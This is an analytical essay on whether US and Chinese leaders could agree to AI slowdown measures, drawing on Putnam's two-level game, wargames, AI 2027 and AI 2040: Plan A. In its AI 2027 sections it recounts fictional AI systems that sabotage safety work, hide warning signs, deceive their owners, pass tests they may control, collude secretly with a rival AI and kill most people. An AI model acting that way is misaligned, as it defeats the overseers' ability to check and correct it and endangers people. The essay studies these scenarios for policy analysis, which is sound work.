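# Political feasibility of US–China measures to slow or defuse the AI race

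## The AI rivalry, the proposed remedies and how feasibility is judged

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other's progress as a danger. Officials, researchers and companies have proposed de-escalation measures, meaning steps that would slow the competition, make it less secret or make it less likely to end in a crisis. These range from small steps, such as a direct line for reporting accidents, to slowing or stopping the development of AI. Most need the consent of parties that have reasons to refuse, such as presidents and party leaders, legislators, generals, chipmakers and AI companies. Political feasibility is the chance that those whose consent a measure needs will adopt it, carry it out and keep it in force.

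### Why both governments race, and how close they are

American policy favours speed. President Trump began his second term with an order to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). The White House's AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, justified this speed by saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*).

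Chinese leaders have their own reason to hurry, because China depends on the United States for advanced technology, software and machinery, and Washington could cut off the supply. *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump*, an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, links this dependence to a drive for self-reliance that includes the 15th Five-Year Plan's goal of breakthroughs in core technologies such as semiconductors and AI. Americans depend on China too, for rare earth minerals, magnets and drug ingredients. The Brookings analyst expects both leaders to keep their trade truce while they hurry to reduce these dependencies. That would calm the relationship without making either side less competitive.

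Much of the contest depends on compute, the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. Export controls are US rules that forbid selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China or require a licence to do so. The first Trump administration began the chip controls in 2020 and the Biden administration expanded them four times, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading American labs now have roughly sixteen times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese labs rent abroad (cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*). On past trends, such an advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the institute estimates that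 Chinese labs recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Estimates of the actual gap disagree, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and uses it to estimate how many months Chinese models trail the American frontier. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months, ranging from four to fourteen, in data through December 2025. The ChinaTalk piece would add about two months, since American labs often keep their strongest models in-house for a while before release.

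Gaps in test scores look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the two countries' best models 2.7 per cent apart (Caixin Global, 2026). In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3 per cent gap on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks, where the best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and the best from the American company Anthropic scored 83.4. But when strong models cluster near the top of a test, a two-point difference can represent months of work. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026), which reported the analyst's finding, adds that only three of the top fifteen models on the list were Chinese.

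Tests of particular skills can still show a wide gap between Chinese and American models. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested how well Kimi K3, then the leading Chinese model, could attack computer systems (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Rankings also change quickly. K3 was third in the world on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese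 models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. Six to nine months is a fair estimate of the gap in late 2026, though the uncertainty is large.

### The measures, from a hotline to a halt

The main proposals run as follows, in order of what they demand.

| Measure | What each government would do | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warn the other directly of a serious AI accident or attack | Some secrecy about its own failures |
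| Shared testing practice | Compare methods for finding dangerous abilities in models, and adopt similar ones | Some knowledge of how it tests and what worries it |
| Limits on military use | Promise to keep AI out of certain weapons decisions | Military options |
| Parallel domestic rules | Bind its own companies with similar safety rules, without a treaty | Some of its companies' speed and freedom |
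| Verified slowdown | Keep AI development within an agreed pace and let the other side check | Speed, and secrecy about chips and data centres |
| Halt | Stop developing more capable AI | The commercial and military gains it hoped for |

This order is only a rough guide to political difficulty. Parallel domestic rules don't require foreign inspections, but in the United States they may need a majority in Congress, and they apply to companies experienced in lobbying. A president needs far less support to make a promise about weapons.

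There is some evidence of common ground for shared testing and parallel rules. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in the original languages. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong agreement on the need for transparency towards users. They left out international declarations and concentrated on what each country tells its own people, so the overlap is probably more than diplomatic politeness. But they gathered the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of the main American texts. Agreement about a risk also doesn't settle how to regulate it, and earlier studies that they review contrast American prohibitions with a Chinese system of licences.

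Limits on military uses of AI have gone furthest in practice. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons, which Camp and Bachman consider the most significant advance in official talks that had otherwise yielded little. The Brookings analyst suggests following this with a joint promise never to let AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) launch strategic attacks on the other side's critical infrastructure, satellites or nuclear command. Such promises are easy to make partly because outsiders can hardly check them.

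A verified slowdown or halt requires much more, because each side must be able to detect cheating by the other. A covert project, meaning AI development that a party hides from inspectors in breach of an agreement, might win that party the race. Both governments would therefore have to account for their chips and allow some form of inspection at sites they now guard closely. So far, support has come mostly from companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have backed some form of slowdown after a series of unsettling incidents, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seems ready to follow, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

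Any of these measures might come with an inducement. The Brookings analyst observes that the Trump administration now uses export controls as "potential deal sweeteners" to win Chinese concessions on trade. In a chips-for-safety deal, the United States would ease the controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety instead. A president's freedom to offer such a deal depends in part on the chip bills in Congress.

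### What scenarios can show about politics

Much of the thinking about these measures takes the form of scenarios, which are detailed stories of a possible future with specific dates. People write them for different purposes, which matter a lot when judging what governments would agree to.

A forecast describes what its author expects or what could plausibly happen. *AI 2027*, a well-known example, describes a race between American and Chinese AI projects. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five futures based on whether AI speeds up its own development and whether a single actor dominates it. It lists the assumptions behind each future so that officials can test a policy against all five. A forecast can show how one event might push leaders into the next, and its dates let readers check it later. But its political claims are only as good as the author's guesses.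 In one of the Centre's endings, a wave of AI-driven hacking leads the American, European and Chinese governments to "hastily pass harmonised laws" against publishing the most powerful models. They might, but three very different political systems would have to act at about the same time, and the story's single sentence on this step isn't evidence that they would.

The Brookings analyst deals with this problem by giving signposts for each pathway, so readers can at least check which way events are heading. Regular phone calls between Trump and Xi, for instance, would suggest lasting improvement, while a Chinese refusal to grant general licences for rare earth imports would suggest a break.

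A recommendation written as a future history starts from a policy the author favours and narrates how it succeeds. *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which both governments agree to a verified slowdown, is an example. Writing this way makes the author decide who signs first, what the inspectors do the next morning and who pays, which exposes gaps that a list of principles would hide. Readers learn what a deal would require of politicians, but they need other evidence to judge whether politicians would agree to it, because the story assumes that agreement from the start.

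In a tabletop exercise, people play the governments and companies and respond to events that an organiser introduces. The ending isn't fixed, so players may reject the deal the organiser hoped for or find one the organiser had missed. This brings an exercise closer to testing a proposal than a written story does. It is still a weak test, because the player acting as president doesn't face a real Senate or election, and an American playing Xi Jinping mainly shows what Americans think Xi would do.

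### Adoption, implementation, survival

A measure has to be adopted, implemented and sustained, though people often call one feasible when they mean that a leader might sign it. Adoption, which includes signing, requires approval from those with the authority to give it. Officials, soldiers and companies then have to do what their leaders agreed, including the parts that cost them money or require them to reveal secrets. After that, the measure has to survive elections, changes of leadership and disputes over other issues, such as Taiwan.

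Recent American policy shows why it helps to distinguish between these. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was largely implemented but did not survive. Agencies had already completed most of its tasks when Trump revoked it in 2025. Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum ran into trouble during implementation. It called for a strategy on international AI norms, but as of April 2025 Camp and Bachman could not tell whether officials would ever complete it. Both were domestic measures that did not need a foreign government's agreement.

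Because the chances multiply, a measure with a hypothetical 70 per cent chance at each hurdle, once it has cleared the one before, has about a 34 per cent chance of clearing all three.

### The two-level game

Consent abroad and consent at home depend on each other. In the standard account of how, *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam describes a leader who negotiates at two tables at once. Foreign counterparts sit at one table, and legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the other. Putnam calls the bargaining between governments Level I and the argument inside each country Level II. Any agreement reached at Level I needs ratification at Level II. He uses "ratification" broadly, to include both a two-thirds vote of the US Senate and the cooperation of an industry without which a deal would collapse.

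A country's win-set is the set of all international (Level I) agreements that would win domestic approval in a yes-or-no choice. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

Leaders can need domestic support to ratify a deal even in countries that are not democracies. Putnam gives the example of Japan in 1930, where the military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. In China, a deal on AI would presumably need party bodies, the armed forces, the security services and the companies to go along with it, even though leaders have no Senate to persuade.

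The size of a win-set depends heavily on what people expect to happen without a deal. They compare the proposed agreement with no agreement, not with a perfect one, so the win-set grows when having no agreement starts to look worse. Large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States lose less without a deal, so Putnam expects them to have small win-sets, sign fewer agreements and bargain harder over them. Negotiators can also cite a small win-set as a reason to refuse concessions. American officials did this during the Panama Canal negotiations when they warned several times, accurately, that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators.

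It also carries a danger that Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a leader makes a promise in good faith and cannot get it ratified. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. The other government may find it hard to tell such a failure from cheating, and that confusion could do a lot of damage in a deal over AI, where each side already suspects the other.

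Domestic division can sometimes help negotiations. When a proposal splits a country's interest groups instead of uniting them against the other side, the foreign negotiator may find "silent allies" among them. An American chipmaker that wants to sell to China is a plausible ally for Beijing.

Putnam presented the two tables as a metaphor that still needed a theory, and a later collection of case studies, *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, explored the idea across many negotiations. Locating the limits of a win-set requires evidence about particular senators, ministries and companies, which the model doesn't provide.

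### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the American lead is six months. A slowdown holds back the leader more than the follower, so the two governments are in effect bargaining over how much of the lead remains. Washington would accept a deal that leaves at least four months. Beijing doesn't want to sign an agreement that fixes China far behind, and would accept a lead of at most three months. The win-sets don't overlap, so even skilled diplomats couldn't reach a deal.

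Now suppose that AI agents disable a hospital network and nobody can stop them for two days. Washington, frightened, will now accept any deal that leaves at least two months (*L* ≥ 2). Beijing's position is unchanged, so both sides would accept anything between two and three months. Washington has shifted because it now thinks having no deal would be worse, even though the terms on offer have not improved. In Putnam's model, this is a rise in the cost of no agreement.

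The opening is narrow. If Congress insisted on 2.5 months, the range would shrink to between 2.5 and 3, in Washington's favour, and if it insisted on 3.5, the deadlock would return. A president who misread Congress might sign a deal at 2.5 and then be unable to deliver it. Fear also fades, and if the American minimum returned to four months a year later, a deal at 2.5 would lose the support that got it adopted and struggle to clear the survival hurdle. If Americans blamed China for the incident, their minimum could instead rise to five months from the start.

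The zone of agreement in the example is one month wide, but published estimates of the actual lead differ by more than that, so real negotiators could not define the zone so precisely. They also could not simply subtract the length of a slowdown from the lead. An article in ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs learn so much from American models that delaying the release of those models would slow the Chinese labs too. If that is right, Washington could slow down by more than the subtraction suggests before reaching its minimum lead.

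It is not clear that Washington has a minimum lead in mind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead allows, and should keep that lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, but the policies they favoured implied "the larger, the better". A government that thinks this way can keep raising its minimum as its lead grows, in which case a larger lead brings a deal no closer.

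## AI 2027 and tabletop exercises: how simulated rivals reach a deal or fail to

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a forecast written as a story. It follows the race between the United States and China almost month by month until AI systems far more capable than people arrive. Rodriguez and Cox, who made a video about the team's later work, say millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance. Both of the story's endings include a treaty between the two countries, with AI systems working out the central terms after humans have failed to agree.

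### From the theft to the vote

In the story, the leading American company is OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has roughly 12 per cent of the world's AI compute. The General Secretary, who has until then distrusted software companies, commits to the race. He pools the country's AI research and sends most new chips to one guarded site beside a nuclear power plant.

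In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, in February 2027. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. American officials had just discussed nationalising OpenBrain, but the President listened to advisers from the technology industry and only tightened the company's security requirements. After the theft he authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival. The attacks do little damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries also move forces around Taiwan.

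In the AI 2027 scenario, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research by August, and its Chinese rival DeepCent is two months behind. American officials ask the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. Diplomats outline an arms control treaty, but the administration would rather extend its lead. China has a tenth of the world's compute, while American companies together have 70 per cent. China therefore has good reason to want a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

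Then OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging the work meant to keep AI systems under human control. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments, including China's, call for a pause, and a frightened White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would reverse the decision.

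### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, and secretly makes it loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company.

In AI 2027, the General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in November in return for a treaty to pause AI development. DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain, and he fears that the United States could use advanced AI to bring down his government. Chinese safety researchers have also convinced him that the systems themselves may be dangerous. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he sides with them.

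This refusal is the part of the story most relevant to feasibility. Beijing has made a generous offer and the American public likes the idea, but the President refuses because he believes the United States will win without a deal. Failing to agree has become worse for China and less bad for the United States, so in Putnam's terms China's win-set grows while America's shrinks, and this mismatch worsens as the lead widens. The people Qian spoke to in Washington wanted as large a lead as possible, which suggests that a real administration might reason similarly.

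In one ending of AI 2027, each country's AI persuades its own military during 2028 that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm quickly. In 2029 the two governments agree to stop and to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, built to care about the success of both countries. International monitors watch as America swaps out its chips, and China goes through a similar procedure. But the two AI systems have arranged the compromise for their own benefit, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The monitors could confirm which system the chips were running but not what that system would do.

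### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes the other way, OpenBrain cuts the links between Agent-4's many copies and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They catch the copies telling contradictory lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it is much weaker, speeding up AI research only twentyfold compared with Agent-4's seventyfold.

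The United States loses its lead because of the change. The President responds by using the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to close the projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and the leaders of the other companies get places in the merged project.

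The slowdown of the title is a unilateral American one lasting a few months, which the US government uses to prepare a safer system to race with. In December 2027 China asks for a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. Both countries have been developing the technical means to enforce such an agreement, but they still do nothing, because neither government wants to look as if it has given in and neither trusts the technology to expose cheating by the other.

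By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again. Its latest model lays out the President's options, including a compromise with China, and he chooses to race for outright dominance. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, arrives in April.

At a summit in June, American diplomats warn that China's AI, DeepCent-2, is deceiving its owners, and offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick, but they agree to run some American-designed tests themselves. DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it is in charge of security at the data centres where the tests are run.

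In July, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches the American system, Safer-4, and offers to betray China. The two agree to divide the resources of space, with the larger share going to Safer-4. They also draft a public treaty under which both countries will install chips that can run only a jointly designed AI. That AI will enforce the secret deal as well as the treaty. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. Both governments sign. The Vice President, who had been trailing badly in the polls, wins the November election. In 2030, China's own AI systems help overthrow the Communist Party.

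The story is very weak evidence about whether China would consent to a treaty, because in it Beijing accepts one without knowing its real terms, which end the party's rule. A Chinese official who read the story might well conclude that AI systems should be kept out of negotiations altogether.

### What the slowdown ending takes for granted

The President in this ending can gather most of the country's usable AI compute within weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that this is possible because the companies cooperate, since their leaders file no lawsuits and accept token payments. They write elsewhere that forcing unwilling chief executives to give up their data centres would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". OpenBrain's lack of a close American competitor also helps. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives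 OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. If a leading company slowed down alone under those conditions, its American rivals would overtake it before China caught up. Those rivals' leaders would also have far less reason to accept a merger.

Outsiders must also have the power to stop the company. In *AI 2027* they get it only because a leaked memo infuriates the public. Congress can issue subpoenas but doesn't make the decision because, in the story, legislators and courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. That may be a fair guess about a crisis that lasts a few weeks, but it means the whole ending depends on a committee that the White House improvised. In the 2026 follow-up, by contrast, Congress passes an oversight bill.

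The United States also needs a lead large enough to let it slow down without falling behind. OpenBrain is two months ahead at the time of the vote, and by December that lead is gone. The American position survives because OpenBrain then has five times as much compute as DeepCent. Estimates for late 2026 give the United States a lead of six to nine months and perhaps sixteen times the compute, so Washington would seem to have more room to slow down than the fictional President does. But in the scenario, a single theft removes much of OpenBrain's advantage. And once AI does the research, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead represents far more progress than it does today.

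The last requirement is an honest AI negotiator. The treaties in the two endings would look nearly identical to the public, with a jointly designed AI, new chips and international monitoring. They turn out differently because the American AI is loyal to its owners in only one ending. The officials who sign have no independent way to check whether it is loyal. Even in the hopeful ending, AI systems wrote most of the safety tests that Safer-4 passed.

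The introduction to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. A footnote adds that the writers were not hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy and would prefer that the events never happened. Another note, placed where the scenario branches, is headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". The team published its actual recommendation later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

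The race ending is the better forecast, though. Kokotajlo and colleagues reached it by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, and the AI Futures Project admits that it was harder to write because they were steering a difficult situation towards a good result. The compliant chief executives and the treacherous Chinese AI are best read as plot devices for reaching that result. Even with this freedom, the writers didn't have human diplomats reach an agreement in December 2027.

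### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Wargames helped inform *AI 2027*, so the story and the exercises are not fully independent evidence. The longest-running series with a published study is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that academics have been developing since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Players sit around a table with cards and dice, and each player or team acts as the leaders of one government, such as the United States or China, or the executives of one large technology company. They spend resources on developing AI and on other moves, some of them secret, and a game master runs the session.

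*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 of these games, played over four years. Races made the simulated world less stable, and companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments. International cooperation mattered a great deal for avoiding catastrophe, and international agreements were a recurring theme. Players could reach agreements, which is partly encouraging for the prospects of a deal, but they had difficulty making them last.

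The study also describes unexpected crises that sharply changed the course of a game, which fits the idea that a frightening event can widen a win-set. However, it does not report how many games led to cooperation, so readers cannot tell whether agreements were more common after a crisis than without one. Its findings rest on what the facilitators saw and remembered. They are experienced observers, but people tend to remember dramatic betrayals better than routine compliance.

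A count of the games that ended in agreement would be of limited use. If, for illustration, 4 of the 43 games had ended with a lasting agreement, the rate would be 9 per cent, but with so few games the statistical uncertainty would run from about 4 to 22 per cent. Even that range would describe only how often people playing this game reach agreement, and real governments might do so much more or less often.

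### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND, an American research institute, runs exercises that are closer to real decision-making but involve less bargaining. In its "Day After AGI" series, players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. The players face an acute crisis that is also a sign of larger changes to come. One of them, as National Security Adviser, leads the discussion, and the committee recommends what the United States should do.

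Girven, writing for the RAND team, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios within a year. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders played for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or about thirteen players per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a sequence of exercises on a scenario called Two Moonshots, and a companion report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of another, Robot Insurgency.

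These players are more likely to resemble the people who would be involved, but they all play on the American side. If the committee recommends an offer to Beijing, no Chinese team has to decide whether to accept it, so the organisers have to decide what China does. In Putnam's terms, the exercise covers part of the domestic debate in the United States but leaves out the negotiation between the two countries. It can help show whether American officials would think of proposing a deal, but not whether they would get one.

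RAND has also held three exercises in Europe, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes the scenario, in which criminals use a government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, an equally capable rival model appears with few safety limits. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so the officials lose whatever leverage they had gained from controlling the original model.

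Neither Washington nor Beijing took part in that exercise, but the scenario is relevant to a slowdown between them because limits on known projects lose much of their force once an equally capable system is available outside those projects. The officials also spent a good deal of time discussing when a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. In *AI 2027*, everyone recognises the crisis as soon as the memo leaks, but real officials might still be arguing about what counts as a crisis while the chance for a deal passed.

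### How far to trust the games

People who choose to play games about AI catastrophe probably worry about AI more than most politicians do, which could make them more willing to cooperate. They may also enjoy winning games, which would make them less willing. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so nobody can simply adjust the games' results up or down to fit real leaders.

The designers' beliefs also influence the results through the rules, which set how quickly AI improves, how likely a rushed system is to cause a disaster, and how easily a player can cheat undetected. If the rules make rushed development dangerous, players will find that racing is dangerous, which partly repeats what the designers already thought. Similarly, if the rules make secret projects easy and inspections weak, players will break many agreements, whoever they are.

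Domestic politics is the least developed part of the games. Intelligence Rising represents elections and Congress with dice rolls and checks rather than players. A roll can block a treaty, but there are no legislators who can be lobbied by a chipmaker, trade their votes for a factory in their home state, or turn against a deal because the president's party is behind in the polls. A single person can play all of China without having to persuade generals or security services. The games therefore leave out most of what Putnam means by ratification, and with it much of what makes agreements hard to adopt and keep in force.

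Players lose almost nothing outside the game by conceding, which should make agreements easier to reach than in real negotiations. The agreements reached in Intelligence Rising are therefore weak evidence that real governments would sign. But players also don't have to fear for their families if the simulated race goes wrong, so real leaders who had come to believe in the danger might accept terms that players would refuse.

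Games are probably more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting whether governments will agree. Organisers could run the same crisis many times, give half of the groups a reliable way to inspect each other's data centres, and see whether those groups keep more of their agreements. They could also vary the size of the American lead, or add a team of senators who have to approve the result. The players would still be volunteers, but many of the distortions would affect both sets of groups similarly because they would share the same rules and kinds of players. RAND already repeats its scenarios often enough to attempt this, though it would need to add a Chinese team.

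## AI 2040: Plan A, a verified slowdown agreed by both governments

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes how the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In this scenario human diplomats settle the race, which they do in neither ending of the same team's *AI 2027*. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the plan and call it "the least bad plan we currently know of". It is 90 pages long, according to the company blog Timewell, and more than a dozen supplements cover the details.

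Only part of Plan A is a recommendation, though its authors describe it as one. Kokotajlo explained later that month, in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that a few central policies are recommendations and nearly everything else is what the authors think would happen if governments adopted them. A contributor to the scenario, speaking only for himself in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), gives a simpler rule, which is that the United States makes only good choices and everyone else behaves naturally, including by cheating when that benefits them. The authors therefore assume that an American president will want a deal, but present China's acceptance as a forecast.

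### From the crisis to 2040

The story begins with a series of alarming AI incidents in the late 2020s. Both presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI, and officials conclude that they can't control the technology while everyone is racing. Analysts warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone. The president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. Timewell lists the alternatives as sabotaging the Chinese projects (Plan B), using part of the American lead to work on safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D), and halting indefinitely (Plan S).

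In the scenario, China accepts the slowdown. AI 2040: Plan A expects Chinese leaders to share some American fears by then and to see that they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

In 2029 companies stop developing new models for about six months while the two governments set up inspections. New chips are the easiest to monitor because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, can make them. The governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and both governments send auditors to check.

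Each government must then show the other where its existing chips are. Most are in data centres too big to hide and using too much electricity to go unnoticed, and investigators trace the rest through sales records. The chips go to licensed sites that the other side's auditors may enter. Engineers alter the older data centres to serve customers but not run large training jobs, and companies train new models only in new, closely monitored data centres.

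From the early 2030s, the two governments set a ceiling on how capable a model may be and raise it together at the same rate. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build the models. Other countries join them over a year or two in a body called the Consortium.

In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising, at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers then put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, the problem of reliably giving AI systems the goals people intend. The AIs run inside guarded data centres whose outgoing connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. If nobody solves alignment, the pause continues.

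"AI 2040: Plan A" describes an economy that keeps growing during the slowdown. World output grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and governments eventually cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, and the rest live on a "citizens' dividend" funded by AI. It is easier to win support for this plan than the word "slowdown" suggests, because politicians don't have to ask voters to become poorer. But they would have to manage the end of most jobs within two presidential terms.

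In the scenario, governments give AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons around 2040, once researchers trust them fully. Giving AIs the nuclear decision would break the promise that Biden and Xi made in 2024. Superintelligence follows soon after the handover. A contributor to the essay says the intelligence explosion comes this quickly only for the sake of the narrative, and that waiting until 2100 would be fine if the AIs advised it.

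The ten-year schedule is based partly on pessimism about how long treaties last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the US–Russian treaties limiting nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undid them, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A hidden project would also become more dangerous over time, as better chips and algorithms reduced the compute it needed. The authors therefore want to use the agreement while it lasts.

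### Four principles and their price

Kokotajlo sums up the deal in four principles and considers buying time the most important. Governments would forbid intelligence explosions but let companies keep improving their models at something like the pace of recent decades. Washington would have to restrain its companies just as they are about to pull away from everyone else. Beijing would have to restrain its companies too, but would give up less.

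Research transparency would require companies to publish what happens in the data centres where they train models, including the models' design and training methods. Customers' conversations and the model weights would stay secret, so a rival could copy the design and methods but not take the trained model. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the rest of Plan A as an old and simple idea, an arms control deal that frees each side from worrying that the other will race ahead.

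Full publication is the most ambitious part of the plan, and Kokotajlo thinks it is probably the least likely to happen. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms, which he calls "a serious concession to China". The Communist Party would have to let foreigners read the daily records of China's most important laboratories. Some of the authors thought ordinary audits would be enough, but Kokotajlo worried that companies could fool a few government auditors, or wait until they had left.

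Wide diffusion means letting companies in many countries reach the frontier of AI development, so that no government or chief executive controls the only advanced AI. Slower progress and open research would largely bring this about. The US government would have to accept Chinese companies as equals, and both governments would give up the hope of winning the AI race outright.

The principle of reversibility deals with what happens if the agreement fails. Companies would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so a new race could begin with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. To prevent this, each government would be able to destroy whatever the other had built since the deal. Chips could stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, while China built its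 new ones in Canada, within reach of the United States. Either way, each government would give its main rival the means to destroy a growing part of its economy.

### The authors' odds

*AI 2040: Plan A* doesn't claim that the two governments will probably agree to a verified slowdown. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman credits the authors with honesty for publishing low odds, but thinks those odds expose the plan's main weakness. The estimates come from several places.

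| Quantity | Estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips that investigators could trace | 98.5 per cent | The scenario's Covert Project Supplement, cited in *Introducing Plan A*, July 2026 |
| Useful compute in large data centres that governments could declare | About 99 per cent | The scenario's compute supplement, cited by Kokotajlo to 80,000 Hours, late July 2026 |
| First round of verification hardware | Under $10 billion | Kokotajlo, same interview |
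| Added cost of each new data centre | 0.1 to 1 per cent | Kokotajlo, same interview |
| Chance that Plan A happens | 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the author | The scenario, as reported by Friedman |
| Chance of Plan A "or something like it" | 5 to 20 per cent | 80,000 Hours, late July 2026 |
| Collapse or serious impairment within ten years | About 48 per cent | The authors' analysis, as reported by Friedman |
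| Total catastrophe even under Plan A | About 15 per cent | Kokotajlo, same interview |

The later, higher range for adoption may not mean that the authors have become more hopeful, because it also covers deals that merely resemble Plan A. Lawfare does mention, though, in introducing a podcast with Kokotajlo, that he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

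Feasibility depends on whether a deal lasts as well as whether governments adopt it. If a deal has a 52 per cent chance of staying in good working order for ten years, the two ranges for adoption imply a roughly 2 to 10 per cent chance that governments will make the deal and keep it that long. If the 48 per cent risk of failure is spread evenly over the ten years, it is about 6 per cent a year, or 23 per cent in each four-year presidential term.

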